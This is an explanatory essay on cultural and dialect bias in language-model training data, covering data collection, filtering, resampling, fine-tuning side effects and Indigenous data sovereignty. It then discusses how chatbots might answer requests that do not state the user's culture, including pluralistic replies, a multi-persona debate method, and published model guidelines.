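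### Why more data could make prejudice worse

More recordings of an accent should help software to transcribe it. More text in a dialect may not help the people a model judges, because a model has to recognise a dialect before it can apply a stereotype. Suppose a model recognises the dialect in a share *r* of the texts and then takes *d* points off the writer's rating. The average penalty is

*r* × *d*

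If extra text raises *r* from 40% to 90% and *d* stays at 1 point, the average penalty rises from 0.4 to 0.9 points. Speakers of the dialect would end up better off than at the start only if the extra text also reduced *d* to below about 0.44 points.

Some evidence supports this pattern. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood AAL better and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Larger models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of data. For AAL, *r* may already be close to its maximum. Yang found that a simple classifier could identify, with at least 99% accuracy, which version of a problem nine models had been given from their internal states. This doesn't show that the models use that information to judge anyone. The danger may be greater for varieties that models can hardly recognise yet, such as the English of Meitei speakers.

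The result also depends on what the extra text contains. A project led by Queen Mary University of London asked people in the UK about accent labels such as "Cockney" and "Birmingham English". Respondents tended to rate working-class and ethnic accents low and middle-class "standard" speech as the most prestigious. Text about accents probably contains similar attitudes, and a model trained on more of it will learn them more thoroughly. The project also found that people in positions of power can resist this bias, so an employer can't excuse a prejudiced model by saying that any interviewer would have shown the same prejudice.

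Text in which speakers of a dialect write about medicine, law or their own work could reduce *d*, because it would pair the dialect with expertise in the training data. But annotators judged that about half of the texts with AAL features in C4 were probably not by native speakers. Doubling such material would train a model on more imitations of AAL and any stereotypes they contain.

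## Adding missing cultures to the data, and who decides

A developer who wants a model to know more about Meitei weddings can collect new text, give more weight to relevant text already in the data, or correct the model after pretraining. There is less evidence that these methods work than that the gaps exist. Some of them also help one group while harming another.

### Finding more pages

Through the Web Languages Project, volunteers send Common Crawl the addresses of non-English websites, and its engineers add them to the list from which the crawler starts. When Common Crawl (2024) introduced the project, it and MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, also asked volunteers to label the language of web text. Common Crawl hopes to use these labels to train a small classifier that would help the crawler choose pages as it runs.

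If each of the roughly 4,700 addresses volunteers have sent in led to 1,000 pages, the project would add 4.7 million pages, about 0.2% of the April 2026 crawl, and English's share would hardly change. But the crawl holds only about 22,000 pages in Tigrinya, so one new 1,000-page Tigrinya site would increase that number by nearly 5%. Comparing each language's page count before and after its speakers sent in addresses would be a much better measure of the project than English's overall share.

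### A radio station that trains its own models

Web crawlers can't collect material that nobody has put online. Te Hiku Media, a radio station set up by the tribes of New Zealand's far north, has recorded Māori speech since 1990 and now uses the recordings to train speech recognition. Its staff describe the work in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). Nine of the 11 people on the project are Indigenous. Language specialists transcribe and check each recording before it enters the training set, and they can keep out knowledge that the community doesn't share openly.

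The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone, because the team also switched to a newer type of model.

One new version had a lower average error rate than earlier models but was worse at transcribing a regional pronunciation. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *whakarongo* ("listen") as "hakarongo" but spell it with "wh". Earlier models had handled this well, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which is gibberish. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had just added, in which an "h" sound is usually spelled with "h", had made the model worse at transcribing this regional variety.

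The specialists held the model back despite its better score. The team then added about 90 hours of speech with wide regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. Because the team added both, the result doesn't show which one worked.

Other projects collect speech by offering a service. NYU Tandon's *The New Commons Challenge proves the power of data collectives* describes a free emergency line for Malawi's 17.2 million rural residents. Callers report emergencies in their own language, and the recordings also become training data. In 2025, India's tribal affairs ministry launched a translator for languages including Santali and Gondi. Community experts helped collect and check its data, according to IMUNA's *UNPFII 2026 Update Brief*.

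Such collections often stay with the organisation that made them. The Center for Global Development gives the example of Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit that adapted its service using more than a million questions and answers about pregnancy and newborns. The data is proprietary, so it may do little for anyone else. A company that paid for such data and then shared it would also help its competitors. The think tank therefore proposes a centrally funded market that rewards people for contributing local data. It raises the possibility of paying them according to how many more people their data helps to serve, but concedes that tracing one contribution through a model's training is technically hard.

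Counting hours of speech can be as misleading as counting pages. Young men in cities are easier to record than elderly women with poor rural phone connections, and software trained mostly on the men may not understand the women.

### Changing the filters

Developers can recover some text by removing filters, without collecting new data. Removing C4's word-list filter increases the number of documents classified as African American Language (AAL) by 59%, but their share of the corpus only rises from 0.07% to 0.11%.

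Dropping the word list also changes which kinds of AAL the corpus contains. Deas and colleagues used a program that recognises 17 grammatical features of the dialect and found that the list had made every one of them rarer. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering but much less prominent after it. Deas and colleagues suggest the loss may vary with speakers' region and class. The recovered documents would still include keyword spam and song lyrics, so adding them would not necessarily improve the quality of the AAL data.

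Developers could also rank documents within each language or variety. Suppose a single cut-off keeps 60% of American news prose and 10% of Nigerian prose. Keeping the best-scoring 40% of each would treat them more evenly, but developers would first have to identify the Nigerian texts reliably. Even then, a score based on resemblance to chatbot answers would favour the Nigerian texts that sound most like a chatbot.

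### Showing a small corpus more often

Resampling changes how often a model sees the text it already has. If language *i* has *n* tokens, a developer can set its share of training to

shareᵢ = nᵢ^α / Σ nⱼ^α

where the sum covers all the languages and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1, each language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 they all get equal shares. Meta's XLM-R, an older multilingual model, used 0.3.

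Suppose a corpus has a trillion tokens of one language and a billion of another, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. With α = 0.3 the ratio becomes 1,000^0.3, or about 8 to 1. If the model trains on as many tokens as the corpus contains, the results are:

| α | Ratio in training | Small language's share | Times the model sees each small-language text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 126 to 1 | 0.8% | 8 |
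| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 8 to 1 | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 |

At α = 0.3, the model would read every text in the small language 112 times and never see about 11% of the text in the large one. After that many repetitions, it may recite sentences instead of learning how the language works. The large language loses little here, but it would lose much more if a developer did this for a hundred languages. XLM-R's developers also found that adding languages helped the smaller ones at first but eventually lowered overall accuracy unless they made the model bigger.

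Repetition also can't improve the mix of text within a language. If a model trained on a Uyghur corpus 112 times, state outlets would still supply 17.8% of the pages. If much of the Guarani collection were text in other languages that a detector had mislabeled, the model would train on those errors 112 times too. And resampling by language doesn't help Meitei authors who write in English.

Developers can also change the tokeniser, as the work on token lists suited to each language showed. They can use the same formula to choose the sample of text from which they build the list. If the list has a fixed length, adding an Amharic word leaves one less place for words in other languages. Developers also have to decide early, because changing the tokeniser of a finished model means retraining at least part of it.

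### Fine-tuning on a group's survey answers

Fine-tuning is extra training on a small set of examples, so it is much cheaper than pretraining a model again. In a September 2026 audit, Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models from three countries on the importance of God. They also tried to repair two of the models, Bielik and Qwen. For each model, they chose the five groups of people whose answers it had matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen.

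The researchers trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to about 200 other survey questions, none about religion. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Training took less than 15 minutes per model on one graphics processor. They then asked about God again, with the model answering as each of the 63 groups. The table shows the average percentage change in the distance between the models' answers and real people's, so negative numbers are improvements.

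| Groups | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five in the training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Training brought Bielik closer to all five groups it was meant to help, but moved it further from 20 of the 23 Chinese groups. Its five worst matches were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards. Its distance from Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251%. Qwen's training made it a worse match for four of its five target groups.

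The 50% figure makes Bielik's side effect look somewhat larger than it was, because Bielik had matched the Chinese groups unusually well. The Chinese groups' average distance rose from 0.173 to about 0.250, where the Slovak groups had started. The three countries' averages ended up closer together mainly because China's got worse. Lippert-Rasmussen's objection to levelling down fits this case well.

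Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned something about American culture from the other questions and applied it to religion. Their explanation of the side effects suggests a simpler possibility, that the training pushed Bielik's answers upwards for everyone. This would make the answers more accurate for religious populations and less accurate for secular ones, even if the model had learned nothing about either. Qwen's answers also moved up for the Chinese group it matched worst, further from that group's actual answers. Training a copy on the same questions with shuffled answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

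The study used one religious question, and none of its groups was an ethnic minority. Even so, it is a good reason to check how a repair affects groups it wasn't meant for. Across all the groups left out of the training, gains and losses cancelled out and neither model's average changed by a statistically significant amount, so a company that looked only at that average would have concluded the method was safe.

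One way to contain such side effects is to train a separate add-on for each group. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, which has 11 such add-ons and relies on the user to choose a perspective.

### More varied annotators

Adding a few annotators from a missing culture may change less than one would hope. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an American wedding description and 40% a Meitei one. By the preference-training formula given earlier, with β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the best solution favours the American wedding by

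(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If Meitei annotators make up 5% of the raters and all prefer the Meitei description, overall support for it rises to 0.95 × 40% + 5%, or 43%. The odds against it fall to about 17 to 1, so the Meitei wedding would still rarely appear. However carefully a company recruits, pooling everyone's preferences lets the majority win almost every time. Te Hiku's language specialists had more influence because they could stop a release.

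Broader consultation can also shape the instructions that guide post-training. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Huang and colleagues that trained a model on principles collected from the public. Bias fell on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and general knowledge scores changed by no more than 0.1%. But the bias test was written for American English, so it contains little about minority cultures elsewhere.

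### Translated and synthetic text

A developer with little Meitei text could translate a million English web pages into Meitei. The model would get better at the language, but the weddings in those pages would still have white dresses and first dances. Translating Meitei accounts into English would add Meitei customs to the training data but not the language.

An experiment by Jinnai, which Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite, suggests that the content of training text matters more than its language. A model fine-tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one fine-tuned on Japanese text with Western norms. The experiment concerned moral judgements, so it doesn't show that language is unimportant for other tasks. A Meitei speaker who can't read English needs a model trained on text in Meitei as well as on Meitei cultural content.

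A small amount of translated text could make answers worse. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Safer AI for All Languages* that language models tend to retrieve documents in the language of the question, even when only a few exist. A model with access to good English accounts of Meitei weddings might therefore use one badly translated page to answer a question asked in Meitei.

Synthetic text has a related limit, because a model asked to write a thousand accounts of Meitei weddings can only recombine what it has already learned. Training the next model on stories like those GPT-4 Turbo wrote about Odisha would teach it their invented caste names. Te Hiku's synthetic speech was probably still useful because the team needed examples of how people switch languages, and its specialists could check the results.

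### The CARE principles

Apart from changes to training itself, these repairs all need material that somebody wrote or said, and crawlers collect such material without anyone asking for permission. The CARE principles set out what Indigenous peoples can expect of those who use their data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Participants in a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the principles in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service.

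The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A public archive of a people's songs, labelled and in a standard format, could meet the FAIR standard without the singers knowing it existed. To meet CARE, the archive would have to benefit the singers' people and respect their authority over it. *Indigenous Data Governance* explains that this authority includes deciding how data represents and identifies them. A people could therefore object to an oversimplified portrayal of itself as well as to the copying of its data.

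*CARE Directs Us Home* (Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2025) treats the CARE principles as a minimum standard and gives priority to local rules where a people has its own. It also applies CARE to data already collected, so on this view a developer can't ignore consent just because a crawl is old.

CARE is non-binding guidance written for Indigenous peoples. The alliance notes interest in applying it more widely, and one work it cites concerns genetic research on Roma. A minority without recognised institutions may still have nobody who can give or refuse consent on its behalf.

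### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media applies similar ideas through its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licences, which apply tribal protocols to the station's software. Anyone who wants to connect to its speech tools must sign a binding agreement, as Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. Users may not use the tools for surveillance or tracking, mine Māori data, build collections of Māori text or speech, or do anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, people who contribute recordings keep ownership of them.

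According to Mahelona's *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), the licence is also meant to build Māori skills and return benefits to the community. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that Te Hiku's Papa Reo project aims to let other small language communities build speech tools while keeping their own data.

A contract binds only those who sign it. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. The Spinoff puts Te Hiku's archive at around 1,000 hours of Māori speech, so OpenAI may have gathered more than Te Hiku without signing a contract.

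In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), members of the Papa Reo project challenged the developers, asking who had given them access to Indigenous data and who had given them the right to build on it and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023).

New Zealand law gives Māori limited help. Kukutai writes that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Communities can attach labels to cultural material in public archives, as the Passamaquoddy of north-eastern North America have done with wax cylinder recordings from 1890. The labels explain how the community wants the recordings used, but nobody can enforce them.

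Technical opt-outs have a similar gap. A tribe can ask Common Crawl not to crawl its site, but it can't make that request for a museum or video platform that holds copies of the tribe's songs.

### UNESCO's conclusions on data commons

In a data commons, a community decides who may use its data and on what terms, and receives some of the benefit. On 21 October 2026, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, published conclusions that favour this approach for Indigenous languages and culture. They came from a meeting it convened in New York the month before with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarises the main demand as real decision-making power for Indigenous peoples from the earliest stages of design.

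The conclusions aren't binding. The practical programme behind them will train five or six Indigenous-led teams for six months. It aims to help them write proposals that might attract funding, but it won't create any data commons itself, according to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*. An earlier, broader competition attracted more than 175 submissions, so the programme will reach only a small part of the likely demand.

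In *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Verhulst, Harris and colleagues), speakers at a GovLab webinar warned that no single set of rules would suit all communities. A standard agreement imposed from above could become another way of controlling them.

### Sharing the data or keeping control of it

Indigenous communities can lose out if AI training data omits them, and also if companies take their knowledge without consent. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other.

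The Center for Global Development argues for sharing data widely, as long as it isn't sensitive. Two organisations can use the same data at once, so the owner loses nothing by passing it on. If the owner charges for it, some developers will leave it out, and speakers of minority languages will miss some of the progress. Wide sharing is even more useful because data about farming can also improve a model's conversations about health.

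When someone copies a recording, the owner keeps the original but loses control over what others do with the copy. A community might be happy for a hospital to use its recordings but strongly object to their use in police surveillance. It may also care who earns money from them. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), Māori technologist Amber Craig says that data should stay in Māori hands because its value will otherwise leave the community.

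Te Hiku's licence is a compromise that lets outsiders use the tools without receiving the recordings. The drawback is that a Māori speaker may get excellent transcription from Te Hiku's software and still get poor answers from the general chatbot she uses at work.

### The case for a right to stay out

Some communities don't want certain knowledge in any model. The Māori data specialist Karaitiana Taiuru sets out rules for protecting such knowledge in *AI and data governance* (Taiuru). Under these rules, developers need permission from the holder of traditional knowledge before they train a generative model on it. They may never train one on material that is *tapu*, or sacred, including genealogies and photographs of the dead.

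A right to stay out protects a community from a decision that is hard to reverse. A community that refuses can still agree later, but if it agrees and then changes its mind, the company would have to retrain the model or try to remove the influence of the community's data. The company also can't recall copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

Individual permission may not be enough either, because knowledge about a family or tribe belongs to many people. A singer who agrees to share a clan's songs cannot consent for the rest of the clan. But collective control can also silence members. Young people who want a chatbot in their own language may have little say if elders decide, or the other way round. Neither a licence nor the CARE principles can settle such disputes from outside.

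When a community withholds its own material, the training data still contains tourist guides, missionary accounts and state media about it, so the model may keep describing the culture from outside. The United Nations (2026) published a warning that AI trained on poor data may reduce thousands of Indigenous communities to "a handful of stereotypical representations". A community that withholds everything could make this stereotyping worse for itself.

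The strongest case is therefore for letting communities refuse by type of material. A community could share news reports, recipes and everyday conversation, and keep its ceremonies private. Developers could then train the model to respond that it has no details of a ceremony, which is better than inventing them. Crawlers currently collect material unless someone objects, so for this to work, developers would have to treat a community's silence as a refusal when they find its sacred material on somebody else's website.

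### Inclusion for show

A company can add a language to its list of supported languages without giving the people who speak it any influence. Song and colleagues call it "symbolic inclusion" when a company lists a language but its system doesn't work properly in it. Even a system that works well can be objectionable if its developers made all the decisions. Brian Ritchie, a member of the Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded an AI company, told Axios that he hadn't seen Indigenous people involved in training AI (*AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*).

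Builders reply that leaving a language out is harmful too. Inbal Becker-Reshef, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, argues in the company's *Giving every language a voice* (2026) that people can't use AI if it doesn't work in their language. Waiting for every community to agree on terms would leave many people without a service they want now. Microsoft also says communities should be able to manage the data that shapes AI and benefit from it.

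Speed and cost make that promise hard to keep. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, told Axios that consulting Indigenous communities takes a lot of time and money, and that American companies fear falling behind Chinese ones. Companies that skip consultation to move faster still don't have permission to use the data.

Many Indigenous technologists want to take part in AI development. Dan Te Whenua Walker, a Māori technology leader, says that Indigenous communities should help to shape AI instead of only consuming it (Tukaki, 2026, *Who Owns the Future?*). These technologists disagree with the companies mainly over who makes the final decision. In the UN Development Programme's Local Language Accelerators, which have projects in countries such as Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, language communities and other local participants decide who owns the data and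 how to divide the revenue.

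## What a system should do when no culture is stated

Training data will stay uneven even if developers adopt every repair described above, because some peoples are small and others keep part of their knowledge private. How a system responds to users can reduce the harm or add to it.

### Five replies to one request

Suppose a woman in Leicester, England, types "My father died this morning. How do I arrange the funeral?" Her family are Pangals, Muslims from Manipur who speak Meitei. Muslims normally bury their dead as soon as possible, while Hindu Meitei cremate theirs. A chatbot could reply in five ways:

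1. Answer silently by default. It describes embalming, a viewing and a service the following week, as if every funeral went like that.
2. State the assumption. It gives the same advice, but the first line explains that this is a typical American funeral.
3. Ask. It asks where she lives and whether the family follows any religious customs.
4. Infer from cues. It has a record that she once wanted something translated into Meitei, takes her for a Hindu and explains cremation.
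5. Offer several answers. It briefly describes burial, cremation and a few kinds of service.

| Reply | Accuracy for her | Effort for her | Privacy | Risk of stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | Wrong, and she may not notice | None at first, more if she has to correct it | She reveals nothing | Low for her, but other funerals look like exceptions |
| Stated assumption | Wrong, but visibly so | A second request | She reveals nothing until she corrects it | Low |
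| Question | Good, if the model knows the customs | One more message | She has to reveal her religion | Low, unless the answer that follows is a cliché |
| Inference | Wrong, though right for most Meitei speakers | None if the guess is right | The system reuses something she said for another purpose | High |
| Several answers | Probably includes burial, in little detail | More to read | She reveals nothing | Moderate, since each tradition gets a few lines |

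A system that infers a user's culture will repeatedly get it wrong for the same people. For example, a guess based on language would suit most Meitei speakers but always be wrong for the Muslims among them, so it would create a new default within the minority culture.

Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the location when a question depends on a country's rules. A system that has to answer first should briefly outline how several countries differ, and if it describes only one country, it should name that country at the start. They acknowledge that long comparisons are hard to read and that frequent questions are tiring, especially for newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. But newcomers are also the least able to notice that an answer describes the wrong country.

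The table doesn't establish which choice is best, because it is based on reasoning rather than tests with users. Wang and Suresh recorded what models wrote but not what people did with it. They call for user studies to measure whether questions and labels help people notice when the country is wrong, and how much extra work they cause.

A company can also change the reply without meaning to. When Wang and Suresh told the Chinese models to be helpful and concise, the share of English answers that compared several countries fell from 61% to 27%. Most of the comparisons that disappeared were replaced by general principles, which avoid assuming the wrong country but may give a person little to act on.

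### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to serve people who differ:

- **Overton pluralism.** One reply covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism.** The model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
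- **Distributional pluralism.** Over many replies, the model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

An Overton pluralist reply to the woman in Leicester would describe both burial and cremation. A steerable model could explain how to arrange the washing of the body and a quick burial, but only if she mentioned that the family is Muslim. A distributional model would describe one kind of funeral, chosen with a probability that matches local practice. If 80% of the funerals in her area were cremations, she would have a 20% chance of reading about burial, and a smaller chance of reading about a Muslim burial.

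Matching a population is therefore a poor way to advise one person. It makes more sense for fiction, because a thousand stories can include every kind of funeral that a single story can't. Somebody still has to choose the population, and England, Leicester and Manipur would all give different results.

A model can have one kind of pluralism and lack the others. If it gives everybody the same list of five kinds of funeral, each answer covers a wide range, but the answers never vary. Dhingra cites research suggesting that current models tend to do this, including several views in each answer at the expense of variety between answers. A model could also describe a Muslim funeral whenever asked to and still describe an American one to everybody who doesn't specify a culture.

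Overton pluralism is difficult to apply because someone must decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. Listing only widely practised funeral rites would leave out the smallest cultures, but a complete list would be too long to help someone who has to arrange a burial by tomorrow.

### When naming a culture doesn't help

Steering works only if the model can do what the instruction asks, and an instruction can't supply customs that the model never learned. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country improved GPT-4o's match with most national surveys but worsened some matches that had been good. Dierking and colleagues showed that one-sided training can make a model worse at following instructions it used to follow.

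The label may also be too broad. If the woman asked for an answer for an Indian family, the system would probably describe a Hindu cremation, and it might do the same for a Meitei family. An answer for a Muslim family would suit her better, although the details might come from Arab or Pakistani practice. She would also have to add such a phrase to many of her requests, while neighbours who fit the default could leave it out.

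### A debate between five personas

In January 2026, Tan and colleagues published a method that needs no instruction from the user. One model plays five people: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a computer science student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each persona first answers the question according to its own culture. Each then reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground and turning culture-specific details into general principles. Finally, the model merges the five revised answers into one.

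This was tested on 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese. Two scores measured the share of answers without cultural bias. One averages the verdicts of eight AI judges. The other is a vote among several cultural personas, all played by GPT-4o, in which a tie counts as "no bias".

| Model and language | Eight judges, direct answer | Eight judges, debate | Vote, direct answer | Vote, debate |
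|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 47.6% | 57.6% | 69% | 86% |
| Mistral Large, English | 43.9% | 58.0% | 62% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 53.0% | 62.0% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 52.8% | 59.4% | 77% | 83% |
| Mistral Large, Chinese | 45.9% | 52.2% | 60% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 59.4% | 63.5% | 73% | 75% |

Debate alone didn't produce the gain. In a standard debate without cultural roles, GPT-4o scored 39.5% in English, lower than when it answered directly. In a separate test scored by a single judge, the full method reached 80%, compared with 59% without the personas and 61% without the instruction to seek common ground. Adding a third round of debate lowered the score to 64%, perhaps because the answers had become too smooth.

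The size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-4o's English answers, the largest gain came when GPT-4o judged its own work, with the unbiased share rising from 60% to 94% after the debate. When DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, the unbiased share of GPT-4o's answers fell from 30% to 21%. Leaving out GPT-4o as a judge reduces the average gain from 10 percentage points to about 7.

A more basic problem is that neutral answers score better, and in the second round the personas are explicitly told to be general. For the funeral, they might agree on gathering the family, honouring the dead and sharing a meal. This advice would count as unbiased, but it wouldn't tell the woman that she should arrange a burial quickly. Tan and colleagues accept that neutrality isn't the best aim for every task.

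The choice of personas also limits which cultures can appear. The researchers were pleased to see *mansaf* and *ugali* in answers about food, but these are Jordanian and Kenyan dishes, and the personas included a Jordanian and a Kenyan. No persona is from Latin America or an Indigenous people, and an engineer in Chennai represents all of South Asia, including the Meitei.

The method requires no training, but every reply takes 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 calls to the model instead of one. Suppose that all the answers along the way are equally long. The model then writes 11 answers and reads 25, because each of the five personas reads four in the second round and the final summary draws on five. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the reply costs

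11 + 25/5 = 16

times as much as a direct answer. The personas can work at the same time, so the user would wait about three times as long, not 11. A user writing in Amharic would pay this on top of the extra tokens the language already needs. The expense also affected the research, since Tan and colleagues ran each test only once to save money.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. A request with no stated culture is one such situation.

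A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context such as memories and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. It "should not use or mention context merely because it is available".

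In one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Religion raises the same issue. If the woman in Leicester had mentioned her religion months earlier, the model could use it to advise her on the burial, but it shouldn't mention it in an email asking her manager for leave. If she asks how the model used what it knew about her, it should also answer truthfully.

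In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This is a reason not to infer a culture without telling the user, and arguably not to assume one without telling them either. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also says the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

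Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also adds a default of following relevant social norms. This default helps little with the funeral, because the model has no information about whose norms are relevant. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. The version online in May 2026 says that what counts as appropriate on political, religious and other divisive subjects "may vary across regions and cultures". It asks Claude to try to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and warns that a model talking to so many people could contribute to "a homogenization of views". This approach is close to Overton pluralism, but it applies to controversies. Arranging a funeral isn't controversial, so a model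 could follow these passages faithfully and still describe only one kind of funeral. Someone planning one might be helped more by the constitution's general rule that Claude should volunteer information a user would probably want, which could include the country or tradition an answer assumes.

OpenAI collected views from more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed some of these defaults in its Model Spec as a result, while acknowledging that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. A random sample of 1,000 people from around the world would probably include no Meitei.

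A written policy is evidence of how a company wants its models to behave, but only a test can establish how they do behave. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI will share results from new training methods later, but mentions no test of which culture a model assumes. Outsiders can't tell whether developers run such tests privately before a release, but they can run their own afterwards. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood put 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet, both as survey questions and as realistic requests for advice, to compare its answers with data from 90 nations. Using both forms is sensible because a model's survey answers may not match the advice it gives. A developer could do the same before release, and add requests like the one about the funeral.

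### Four commitments a designer can make

A designer can state whom a system serves, whichever reply it gives. If a company states that its chatbot serves people living in England, an answer based on American tax law is plainly an error. Without that statement, the American answers in the jurisdiction audit show only a tendency. The statement also has to be more specific than a country's name if it is to include minorities.

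A designer can also commit to auditing the system with members of the groups it serves. Readers from Odisha would probably have noticed the caste names that GPT-4 Turbo invented in its stories about the state, which an automatic count of castes could easily accept as real. Such an audit needn't be enormous. If a fault appears in 3% of replies, the chance that 100 replies contain at least one example is

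1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

although a reader still has to recognise it. The designer should pay these readers, and recruit enough of them that one person's taste doesn't decide what counts as a fault.

Czolgowski and Iyasele's attempt to repair Bielik made it a worse match for Chinese groups, while the average hardly changed. Publishing the gap for each group would have revealed this side effect. For very small groups, a company may have to publish examples instead, because percentages would be too uncertain and might identify participants.

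Finally, a designer can promise to fix each known gap or disclose it. Developers who kept using C4's word list after Dodge and colleagues reported its effect on African American English would then have had to replace the list or tell customers about that effect. Disclosure is the weaker option, because the woman in Leicester won't see a notice on a website on the day her father dies. It could still help a hospital decide whether to offer the chatbot to bereaved families.
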